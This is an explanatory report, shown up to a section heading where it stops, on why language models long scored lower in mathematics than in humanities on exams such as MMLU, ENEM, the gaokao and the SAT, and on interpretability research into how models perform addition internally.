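# Why calculation has been harder than the humanities for language models, and whether reasoning models close the gap

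## What kinds of question are these, and how does a language model answer them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Since 2020, researchers have tested these models on exams written for people, including school-leaving and university entrance exams. For years the models scored lower in mathematics, physics and chemistry than in history, literature and languages, which is surprising because computers were built to do arithmetic. The gap has since shrunk sharply on some school exams and reversed on several harder tests.

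### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks of text, often part of a word or up to a few digits. A number such as 292.5 usually takes up several tokens. To produce each new token, the model runs the whole input through a neural network with a fixed number of layers, in what is called a forward pass. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model uses as many layers per token to name the capital of Peru as to multiply two long numbers.

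The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers have the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) lists Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites among the usual material. Whatever the network learns of chemistry or history at this stage comes from predicting text about them. The paper's test, known as MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and many later studies use it.

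There are two basic ways to get an exam answer from a model. One is to have it answer directly, without writing out any working first. Hendrycks and colleagues did this by ending every prompt with "Answer:" and counting whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as its choice. The model therefore had to work out its answer in a single forward pass.

The alternative is a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text works like scratch paper. Nunes, Primi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Models on Brazilian University Admission Exams*, tested both methods on ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Their prompts opened with solved sample questions. In one, a couple wants whichever of five designs for a 90,000-litre swimming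 pool has the smallest tiled area. The answer-only prompt gave only the correct option, design II, after this question. The chain-of-thought prompt showed the areas of the floor and four walls added up for each design (147.2 square metres for the first, 101 for the second, and so on) before giving the letter of the correct option.

A conventional model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, has no special training to reason at length before it answers, though it may still write out steps if the prompt allows it. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3, has had that training, mostly by reinforcement learning (adjusting the network according to a reward), and produces a long chain of thought by default. Either kind can also be set up for tool use, which means calling outside software while it answers, such as a proof checker or a Python interpreter, which runs programs. The model writes the program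 as ordinary text, the software runs it, and the model receives the result as further input.

### Recall, interpretation and exact steps

Exam questions can test three things. The first is recall of facts, such as a date, a formula or the plot of a novel. The second is interpretation, or working out what a text means or implies. The third is carrying out exact steps, which means applying rules to numbers or symbols in sequence, where one mistake spoils the result.

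MMLU has fairly clean examples of each kind. "What is the embryological origin of the hyoid bone?" tests recall, because a model can answer it only if it has memorized the answer (the second and third pharyngeal arches). A history question quotes the English Act of Supremacy of 1534 and asks which of four statements describes what Parliament wanted to argue. The better reading is that the Act would end corruption, since Parliament promises in the passage to remove "errors, heresies" and abuses. Another option, that the Act gave the king a new position of authority, is tempting, but the passage describes him as already being head of the Church. Answering this question takes careful reading and little outside knowledge.

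Some questions require exact steps. One example asks whether two logical formulas, "if E, then both F and E" and "not E, and F", are equivalent, contradictory, consistent or inconsistent. E and F can each be true or false, which makes four cases. When both are true, the first formula is true and the second is false, so the two are not equivalent. When E is false and F is true, both formulas are true, so they are consistent. The question requires no knowledge beyond the meaning of a few symbols, but a mistake in one case can change the answer.

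A model can recall a rule without being able to apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues showed this with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. It correctly completed the phrase that lists the order of arithmetic operations (parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on), but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3, the result of ignoring the parentheses. Recall can also fail. When asked for the number of chromosomes in a human body cell, GPT-3 chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence.

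In this report, a recall question is one that a model can answer mainly from stored facts or the text supplied, and a computation-heavy question is one that it must work out through a sequence of exact numerical or symbolic steps. The distinction is one of degree, because most exam questions combine several demands. In *BLUEX*, Almeida, Laitz and colleagues (2023) collected entrance-exam questions from two leading Brazilian universities, UNICAMP and the University of São Paulo (USP), and marked what each question requires. Of the 638 questions without images, 510 need prior knowledge, 551 need understanding of a text, and 188 need mathematical reasoning. At least 423 questions, about two thirds of the set, must therefore need both prior knowledge and understanding of a text.

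A question's subject is a poor guide to what kind of question it is. MMLU classes Formal Logic, which includes truth tables, as humanities and Anatomy as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). One of its chemistry questions, on which salts dissolve in water, requires only memory, while an econometrics question, classed as social science, requires dividing 0.2 by 0.6 to get the average of a time series. Nunes and colleagues found that 18 of the 45 natural-science questions in the 2022 ENEM exam need no image, mathematical reasoning or chemical notation, but none of the 45 mathematics questions met the same criteria. Many questions also belong to more than one subject. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) contains 395 written-answer questions from the same two universities, and their subject labels add up to 789, about two per question.

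Questions can be sorted by the working they require instead of by subject label. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) checked whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response, and treated it as a sign that the question involved equations. The test is crude, but it flags an econometrics problem and does not flag a question about salts.

An average for "STEM" mixes anatomy questions with calculus, and a humanities average may include logic exercises. If exact steps are hard for models, comparing STEM with the humanities will understate that difficulty, and using mathematics alone in place of STEM will give a closer estimate.

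### A chemistry question and a literature question

*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), a collection of Brazilian entrance-exam questions, includes a chemistry question labelled as coming from the 2018 exam of ITA, an aeronautical engineering school. Students must calculate how many litres of sulfur dioxide gas form when a 390 g sample of calcium sulfite, 25% of it impurities by mass, reacts with concentrated hydrochloric acid at 2 atmospheres and 300 kelvin. The options are 22.4, 30.0, 40.0, 54.6 and 72.8. The question gives the molar masses of calcium, sulfur and oxygen, meaning the mass in grams of one mole, the chemist's standard count of atoms. The Portuguese wording on the exam-preparation site Estratégia Vestibulares also includes an instruction to treat the gas as ideal, but neither version gives the gas constant.

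Four facts have to come from memory (or, for the constant, perhaps from elsewhere in an exam booklet):

- the formula of calcium sulfite, CaSO₃;
- the reaction, CaSO₃ + 2 HCl → CaCl₂ + H₂O + SO₂, in which each unit of sulfite releases one molecule of sulfur dioxide;
- the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which ties pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T together;
- the gas constant R, about 0.082 in units of litres, atmospheres, moles and kelvin.

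Then comes the calculation:

1. Only 75% of the sample reacts: 390 × 0.75 = 292.5 g.
2. One mole of CaSO₃ weighs 40 + 32 + 3 × 16 = 120 g.
3. The sample therefore holds 292.5 ÷ 120 = 2.4375 moles of sulfite and releases as many moles of gas.
4. The volume is nRT ÷ P = 2.4375 × 0.082 × 300 ÷ 2, or 29.98 litres, which rounds to 30.0.

That makes nine elementary operations, counting the subtraction that turns 25% into 75%. A solver who gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all nine right only 63% of the time. The options are far enough apart that some rounding does no harm, but a missing step leads to a wrong answer. Leaving out the impurities gives 40.0. Using 22.4 litres per mole, a figure that many students memorise but that holds only at 0 °C and 1 atmosphere, gives 54.6. Making both mistakes gives 72.8. Each of these wrong answers is among the options, so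 nothing alerts the solver to the error.

The literature question that Godoy prints beside it is about *Heart, Head and Stomach*, a novel by the nineteenth-century Portuguese writer Camilo Castelo Branco. The question describes the novel as atypical of his fiction. Each option lists several features, such as a parody of romantic life or a caricature of concerns about social position, and the candidate must choose the option whose features are all correct. The question contains no numbers. To answer it, the candidate must remember the book, or what critics have written about it, and judge whether "parody" or "caricature" fits the element it describes. Remembering part of the plot may be enough to rule out an option or two.

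The judgment is also open to dispute in a way that the chemistry answer, 292.5 grams, is not. In an interview published by Ateliê (2018), a Brazilian publisher that sells the novel, the interviewee rejected the question's premise, arguing that Camilo wrote many kinds of story, some lyrical and some joking, so this book cannot be called atypical.

Godoy labels this question FUVEST 2019, after the admission exam for USP, but the label is doubtful because the question has four options. According to the booklet that Fuvest (2018), the foundation in charge of the exam, printed for the 2019 admissions round, every question has five. UNICAMP uses four. The number of options doesn't affect the kind of demand a question makes, but it matters a good deal for what a score means.

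### What a score means

The subject gap is a model's humanities score minus its mathematics score on the same exam, in percentage points. A positive gap means mathematics is harder for the model. Across the twenty models that Godoy tested, accuracy was 93.9% in the human sciences (history, geography, sociology and philosophy) and 62.7% in mathematics, a subject gap of 31.2 points.

Part of any multiple-choice score is luck. The guessing rate is the score that random choice would earn: 25% with four options, 20% with five. In the BLUEX collection, which combines UNICAMP's four-option questions with USP's five-option ones, it works out at 22%. Suppose a model can really answer a share k of the questions and picks at random among n options on the others. Its expected score s is then

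s = k + (1 − k) / n

and the same ability gives different scores on different exams:

| Share of questions the model can answer | Score with 4 options | Score with 5 options | Score with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 36% | 28% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 92% | 91% |

The distortion is largest for weak models, and models were weak at mathematics for years. It also shrinks the measured gap between subjects to 1 − 1/n of its true size, where n is the number of options. If a model can answer 40 percentage points more of the humanities questions than of the mathematics questions, the measured gap is 30 points with four options, 32 with five and 36 with ten. Two exams with different numbers of options can therefore show different gaps for the same model.

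The formula is a simplification. A model that can rule out one of the four options in the literature question has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, rather than one in four. A model that always leaves out the impurities in the chemistry question will choose 40.0 every time and do worse than chance. Written exams largely remove luck but introduce partial credit. Santos and colleagues split each official answer into separate points and score the fraction that a response covers, so their marks out of ten do not convert into multiple-choice percentages either.

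Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is the other reason for caution. Brazilian entrance exams are public, so Godoy treats the accuracies in *Alvorada-Bench* as upper bounds. The simplest safeguard is to use an exam newer than the model's training data. Nunes and colleagues used the ENEM of November 2022 because their models' training data ended in September 2021. Almeida and colleagues found that the best models did at least as well on older exams as on the 2023 exams, which were too recent to have been in the training data.

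Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of memorising. A model should find memorised text easy to predict, so if GPT-3 had memorised the questions, it should be more accurate in subjects where the question wording is more predictable. The correlation between predictability and accuracy was negative, at −0.43. This is evidence against wholesale memorising, although averages over whole subjects could hide a few memorised questions.

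Contamination is also harder to define for recall than for calculation. A model that has seen "30.0" printed next to the calcium sulfite question can give the right answer without doing any chemistry. But a model that has read ten essays on Camilo's novel has learned the subject much as a student would, even if one of the essays contains the answer.

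## How large was the gap before reasoning models?

In 2020 the average gap was small, but scores differed widely between individual subjects. The evidence comes from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, each with at least 100 four-option test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues had students collect the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The prompt began with up to five example questions from the same subject, each followed by the letter of the correct answer, and the model then had to answer a new question without writing out any working.

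OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes. The three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), scored 43.9%. By discipline, it scored 50.4% in the social sciences, 40.8% in the humanities, 36.7% in STEM and 48.8% on a mixed group that includes medicine and business. The humanities led STEM by only 4.1 points. Correcting for guessing with the formula given earlier widens the lead slightly, with GPT-3 able to answer about 21% of the humanities questions and 16% of the STEM questions.

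The spread across individual subjects was far wider. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, one point above the guessing rate. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were STEM subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation. The STEM average partly hides this weakness because it includes memory-based subjects such as anatomy.

UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained specifically on question-answering datasets, also scored lower in STEM than in the humanities, by 5.4 points. Its overall score was 48.9%, higher than GPT-3's.

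### Facts and procedures

Hendrycks and colleagues conjectured that GPT-3 had picked up declarative knowledge (facts) more readily than procedural knowledge (how to carry something out). For example, GPT-3 could list the order of arithmetic operations but did not consistently apply it. Consistent with the conjecture, GPT-3 scored 35.0% in college mathematics but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics, which people learn first and which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as calculation-heavy. This small difference may be due to chance, however, because a score based on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly five points.

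MMLU also could not rule out an alternative to the conjecture. A model may have learned a procedure but be unable to run all its steps in a single forward pass, and it would then choose the wrong answer just as if it had never learned the procedure.

Two verbal subjects, professional law and moral scenarios, also had especially low scores, even though they are classed as humanities. Missing facts do not seem to be the whole problem in law. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on about 2,000 additional law questions, and it scored 32.8%. Also training it on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score only to 36.1%.

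One possible reason is that these questions, although they contain no arithmetic, also have several parts. In one law question, a man angry about a noisy party fires through his neighbour's window, aiming at the ceiling, and the bullet ricochets and kills a guest. The candidate has to compare the facts with the definitions of several crimes. A moral scenarios question describes two actions, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs, and asks which of them are clearly wrong. The answer counts only if both judgments are right, so a model that judged each action correctly 70% of the time, independently, would get 49% of the questions right. If this explanation is right, the weak subjects all require applying rules several times. Hendrycks and colleagues instead took the two results as a sign that models were poor at predicting what people approve of. It isn't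 possible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

A later experiment tested the distinction between facts and procedures more directly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, had GPT-4 split the solution to each problem into two kinds of hint: the facts that the solution uses, and a general plan for solving the problem with the facts left out. They then gave 32 models the questions with one kind of hint, both or neither. If a model's error rate is e₀ without hints and e₁ with them, the hint's score is

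(e₀ − e₁) / e₀

which is the share of errors that the hint removed. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the plan helped more than twice as much as the facts (5.14 against 2.15 on the scale used in the paper). On MMLU's humanities questions the facts helped more (1.53 against 0.59). So far this agrees with the conjecture.

The STEM questions in MMLU fit the conjecture less well. Facts and plans helped about equally on these questions, and neither helped much (0.80 and 0.72). On MATH, a set of harder high-school problems, facts helped about three times as much as plans. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to follow a complicated plan. A plan also leaves the arithmetic to the model, so it cannot fix mistakes in execution. The experiment supports the conjecture for simple sums but leaves it open for harder problems.

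### National exams in 2023

These results come from GPT-3.5, the early ChatGPT and GPT-4. Later models have surpassed all three, so the results are now useful as a record of the gap before reasoning models existed.

The gap was very wide on Brazil's ENEM. Nunes and colleagues removed every question from the 2022 exam that depended on an image, which left 118 questions, only 22 of them in mathematics. With a prompt containing only the question, GPT-3.5-turbo got 4 of the 22 right, or 18.2%, slightly below the guessing rate of 20%. It scored 91.9% in the human sciences. GPT-4 scored 40.9% in mathematics and 94.6% in the human sciences, a gap of 53.7 points.

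Solved examples that showed only the answers raised GPT-4's mathematics score to 50.0%. Examples with written steps raised it to 72.7%, while its human-sciences score stayed at 94.6%. The gap fell to 21.9 points without any change to the model, so a good part of it came from how the researchers had asked the questions. The mathematics scores are rough, though, because each question was worth 4.5 points. *To CoT or not to CoT?* later found the same pattern across many tests, with written steps helping mainly where an equals sign appears.

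In *Investigating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Mathematical Reasoning and Problem Solving*, Dao and Le (2023) gave ChatGPT 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from Vietnam's national school-leaving exam. It got 147 right, or 58.8%. Their prompt asked for the chosen letter before the explanation, so ChatGPT could not use its working to improve its answer.

The exam sorts its questions into four levels of difficulty, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell at each one:

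| Level | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 103 | 85 | 83% |
| Comprehension | 77 | 48 | 62% |
| Application | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| High application | 29 | 3 | 10% |

*VNHSGE* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2023), which presents a larger collection of questions from the same exam, describes the knowledge questions in mathematics as taking one or two steps and the application questions as combining several ideas over many steps. One would expect this fall in accuracy if errors build up from step to step. Some errors arose because ChatGPT could not see images. It got only 20 of 57 questions right on derivatives and their applications, a topic full of graphs and tables.

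Dao and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's BingChat on the larger collection, which covers nine subjects. They concluded that both performed at a human level in literature, English, history, geography and civic education, but had room to improve in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

China's college entrance exam, the gaokao, allows a comparison between multiple-choice and written questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, collected 2,811 questions from the exams of 2010 to 2022. They prompted each model to think step by step and write its analysis before its answer. A program marked 1,781 of the questions, most of them multiple-choice, and pairs of teachers marked the other 1,030. Each model's total, converted to the exam's 750-point scale, was higher for the humanities stream than for the science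 stream. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 480 in the humanities and 434 in the sciences, although both streams include Chinese, English and mathematics.

On the machine-marked questions, GPT-4 scored 74.2% in history and 54.5% in science-stream mathematics, a gap of 19.7 points. On the teacher-marked questions it scored 59.9% and 24.6%, a gap of 35.3 points. Guessing explains part of the difference between these gaps, because the machine-marked questions offer four options. Correcting for guessing widens the first gap to about 26 points, which still leaves it about nine points smaller than the second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the written mathematics questions require more steps. They also checked for contamination by testing the models on machine-marked questions from the 2023 exam, where GPT-4 scored 71.0% overall, against 71.6% on the older questions.

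The gaokao results do not divide neatly into sciences and humanities. GPT-4 scored 83.0% on the machine-marked biology questions, higher than in history. English was one of its best subjects, at 93.2%, but Chinese was one of its worst, at 52.1%, slightly below mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report that models had trouble with long Chinese texts.

In *AGIEval*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on another set of gaokao questions and on the SAT, the American college admission test. GPT-4 first gave only its answers and then, in a separate run, wrote an explanation before each answer. Writing the explanation raised its SAT mathematics score from 64.6% to 95.0% and slightly lowered its English score, from 88.8% to 85.9%. With written steps, a conventional model therefore already scored higher in mathematics than in English on the SAT in 2023. SAT questions are available online,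 so memorised answers may have inflated both scores.

The same method raised GPT-4's multiple-choice score on gaokao mathematics only from 47.0% to 50.7%. Zhong and colleagues point to language as the reason, because written steps helped on the English-language mathematics tests but often did not help on the Chinese ones. The difficulty of the questions could also explain the result, since the two exams differ in both language and difficulty. Zhong and colleagues also warn that chat models sometimes write out steps without being asked, so some of the supposedly direct answers may have used written steps too.

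The table shows how much the subject gap depended on the exam and the prompt, even for a single model. "Direct" means the prompt did not ask for steps.

| GPT-4 on | Source | Prompt | Mathematics | Compared with | Subject gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM 2022 | Nunes and colleagues | Direct | 40.9% | Human sciences, 94.6% | 53.7 |
| ENEM 2022 | Nunes and colleagues | Written steps | 72.7% | Human sciences, 94.6% | 21.9 |
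| Gaokao, machine-marked | Zhang and colleagues | Written steps | 54.5% | History, 74.2% | 19.7 |
| Gaokao, teacher-marked | Zhang and colleagues | Written steps | 24.6% | History, 59.9% | 35.3 |
| SAT | Zhong and colleagues | Direct | 64.6% | English, 88.8% | 24.2 |
| SAT | Zhong and colleagues | Written steps | 95.0% | English, 85.9% | −9.1 |

### Did human candidates also score lower in mathematics?

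If students also did worse in mathematics than in history, the gap might reflect the exams more than the models. MMLU can't be used to check this because its human scores aren't broken down by subject. Crowd workers without special training averaged 34.5%, and the estimate for experts is 89.8%.

Zhong and colleagues do give human scores by subject for the gaokao. The table sets their estimate for the average candidate beside GPT-4's scores.

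| Gaokao subject | Average candidate | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| History | 64% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| Geography | 65% | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Biology | 68% | 75.7% | 71.9% |
| Chinese | 65% | 53.3% | 44.7% |
| Chemistry | 66% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| Mathematics (multiple choice) | 73% | 47.0% | 50.7% |
| Physics | 71% | 39.0% | 45.5% |

The candidates' averages lie within nine points of each other, while GPT-4's direct scores range over 53 points. The average candidate scored highest in mathematics, nine points above history, but GPT-4 scored 30 points lower in mathematics than in history. The comparison is approximate, because Zhong and colleagues estimated the human averages by scaling candidates' marks to 100, while GPT-4 answered only questions with a fixed correct answer.

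Official averages for Vietnamese students, which Dao and colleagues collected for 2019 to 2022, point the same way. Marks run from 0 to 10.

| Year | Mathematics | Literature | English | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.64 | 5.49 | 4.36 | 4.30 |
| 2020 | 6.67 | 6.61 | 4.58 | 5.19 |
| 2021 | 6.61 | 6.47 | 5.84 | 4.97 |
| 2022 | 6.47 | 6.51 | 5.15 | 6.34 |

Students scored higher in mathematics than in history every year, although the difference nearly vanished in 2022. Their mathematics and literature scores were almost equal in all four years. ChatGPT scored 5.2, 6.6, 6.0 and 6.2 in mathematics on the same four exams, so it was close to the average student, trailing by between 0.07 and 0.61 of a mark. Dao and Le rightly stress that it did worse than most students, since the most common mathematics mark was 7.8 in three of the four years.

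Average marks are a poor measure of how hard a subject is. Exam writers decide how many easy questions to include, and about 70% of the Vietnamese mathematics questions come from the two easier levels. The candidates also differ between subjects, because all of them take mathematics, literature and a foreign language, but only some choose the social-science papers, which include history. English is a foreign language for Vietnamese and Chinese students, while a model like GPT-4 was trained on enormous amounts of English text. We can therefore learn little about mathematics from a student's low mark in English and a model's high one.

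For these reasons, the human scores cannot show that mathematics is easier than history for people, but they can show whether models and people have the same strengths on the same exam. In China and Vietnam, students did relatively well in mathematics and the models did relatively badly. In that sense the gap was peculiar to the models, at least on these two exams. Nunes and colleagues did not compare the models with Brazilian candidates, so the widest gap in the table has no human baseline.

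Models and people also differed within subjects. For *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), experienced gaokao examiners marked complete exam papers answered by models released before the exam took place. Human candidates' performance changed more predictably with question difficulty than the models' did. A model's score on hard questions therefore predicts its score on easy ones less well than a student's would, and an average mathematics score can hide failures on questions that most candidates get right.

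## How does a model calculate without writing anything down, and where does it fail?

GPT-3's MMLU scores did not show whether the model had never learned to calculate or could not fit the steps into one forward pass. Researchers have since looked inside the networks to find out, mostly by studying answers given without written steps.

### How numbers become tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, decides which digits a model receives together. GPT-3's tokenizer gave a token to any string of characters that was frequent enough in its training text, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut every long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Meta's Llama 2 gives each digit its own token.

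Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether the position of the cuts affects addition. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has no token that mixes digits and commas, so writing a number with commas forces the cuts to fall every three digits from the right. The same sum then reaches the model in two different forms:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
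| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When the numbers are split into tokens from the right, each answer token is the sum of the two tokens above it, as in 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. When they are split from the left, the tokens do not line up, because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added. The first tokens add up to 830 + 352 = 1182, but the first answer token holds only three digits, 118. The 2 moves to the start of the next token, where a carry from 208 + 945 = 1153 makes it 3.

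On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in each prompt, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right when the numbers were written without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. A space, full stop, dollar sign or hash sign worked about as well as a comma. Adding extra spaces to the prompt to give the model more tokens to process did not help.

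On a larger set of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either cut when the answer was as long as one of the numbers added. When a final carry made the answer longer than both, accuracy with cuts from the left fell to 8.25%. Apart from a few malformed replies, every wrong answer in this group had its first three digits right and its fourth digit wrong. To get that digit, the 3 in the example above, the model has to combine a leftover digit with a carry. The total number of carries in a sum made no clear difference.

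Whichever way the digits were grouped into tokens, nearly all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. GPT-3.5 did almost as well as it did with commas if it first copied out the problem with the digits regrouped, so it could convert between the two groupings when it had room to write. The gap in accuracy between the groupings was smaller in larger models.

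Tokenization can't explain all arithmetic errors, because models also make mistakes with numbers that fit into a single token. GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, gets about a fifth of two-digit additions wrong.

### What happens inside the network during an addition

Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates it. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. Blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, then transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

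Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these updates in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for the MLPs made of 30 million "features", each of which responds to something a person can often name. They then followed which features drove which others on a given prompt. For 36 + 59 they found two paths running side by side:

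- One path works with rough sizes. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path works with last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to an entry in a memorised addition table, and from there to "the sum ends in 5".

The model needs both paths to get the answer. Among any ten consecutive numbers only one ends in 5, so an estimate near 92 and a final digit of 5 together give 95. The rough path can be off by a few units without changing the answer.

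To test whether the features cause the answer, the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, and the model confidently answered 98. The rough path still worked, but the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. The researchers also found the same table entry for 6 + 9 active outside arithmetic exercises. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Swapping the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

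When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no such process. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to describe addition from human-written texts and learned to do it separately. They also warn that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

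Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way a model represents a single number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three openly available models, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. The vector for a number a turned out to be close to

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

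where C is a matrix fitted to the model. The list has nine entries: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods T. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, hence the name.

Each period works like a clock face. On the face with period 10, the hand goes round once every ten numbers, so 36, 46 and 56 all point to 6. On the face with period 100, every number from 0 to 99 has its own position, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart. Adding turns the hand, so on the first face 6 plus 9 passes 0 and stops at 5, and on the second 36 plus 59 stops near 95. The two faces hold much the same information as the two paths in Claude, and neither needs a carry.

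Kantamneni and Tegmark found roughly where this happens in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers.

They tested this account with activation patching. They saved the vector for the first number while the model solved one sum, then pasted it in while the model solved a sum with a different first number. If the vector holds the information the model uses to add, the logit of the original answer should rise. In GPT-J, it rose by up to 8.34. Pasting in the vector predicted by the helix formula raised it by 7.21, while the vector predicted by a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. Erasing the helix from the model's vectors damaged its addition about as much as erasing the vectors entirely.

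The formula worked less well on other operations. When the model multiplied a number by 1.5, the real vector raised the logit by 7.86, a generic statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.65, and the helix raised it by 5.16. Models may therefore use some additional structure when they multiply.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already given a rather different account of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. It tested them and two versions of Llama 3 on the four basic operations, using numbers that fit into one token. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls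 in a certain range. No single rule gives 158, but their small contributions add up to give it the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

In one test, switching off all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because the other rules still pushed towards the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

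They also found that when Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it got one right. A shortage of rules covering the problem did not explain the failures, because the problems it got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons.

The two groups disagree about whether to call this an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features like those in the helix as only part of the mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see one definite method in all three of their models. Their findings are more similar than this disagreement suggests. A neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 gives the answer's rough size, as the face with period 100 does, and a rule about even numbers is equivalent to a clock face with period 2. Both groups, like Anthropic's, found partial answers computed in parallel and then combined,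 not the column-by-column method that children learn at school. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads one digit per token may work differently.

### Why multiplication is harder than addition

Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes far more than estimating the size of the answer and finding its last digit. For 347 × 268, rounding gives 350 × 270 = 94,500, and 7 × 8 = 56 shows that the answer ends in 6. But 378 numbers within 2% of 94,500 end in 6.

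School multiplication gets the exact answer by working in columns. To multiply 347 by 268, we number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ = 7, a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 3, while b₀ = 8, b₁ = 6 and b₂ = 2. For column k of the answer, we add every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column.

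| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×8 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 4×8 + 7×6 | 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 3×8 + 4×6 + 7×2 | 62 | 7 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| Thousands | 3×6 + 4×2 | 26 | 6 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Ten-thousands | 3×2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 92,996. The calculation takes nine digit products, four additions within columns and four more for the carries. The products do not depend on one another, so a network could look them all up at once, but the carries have to be added in order because each running total depends on the one before it.

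The first and last digits are the easiest. The units digit depends on one product, and the leading 9 follows from the rough estimate. The hundreds digit depends on three products directly and three more through the carry, and the thousands digit depends on eight of the nine. Changing the units digit of the first factor by one, from 347 to 346, would make the answer 92,728 and move the hundreds digit from 9 to 7.

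The order in which a model writes digits also makes calculation harder. People who multiply on paper write the units digit first and work leftwards. A model writes from left to right, and a tokenizer like GPT-4's cuts 92996 into 929 and 96. The first token contains the hundreds digit, so the model has to work out the carry from the tens column before it writes anything.

### What ordinary training fails to teach

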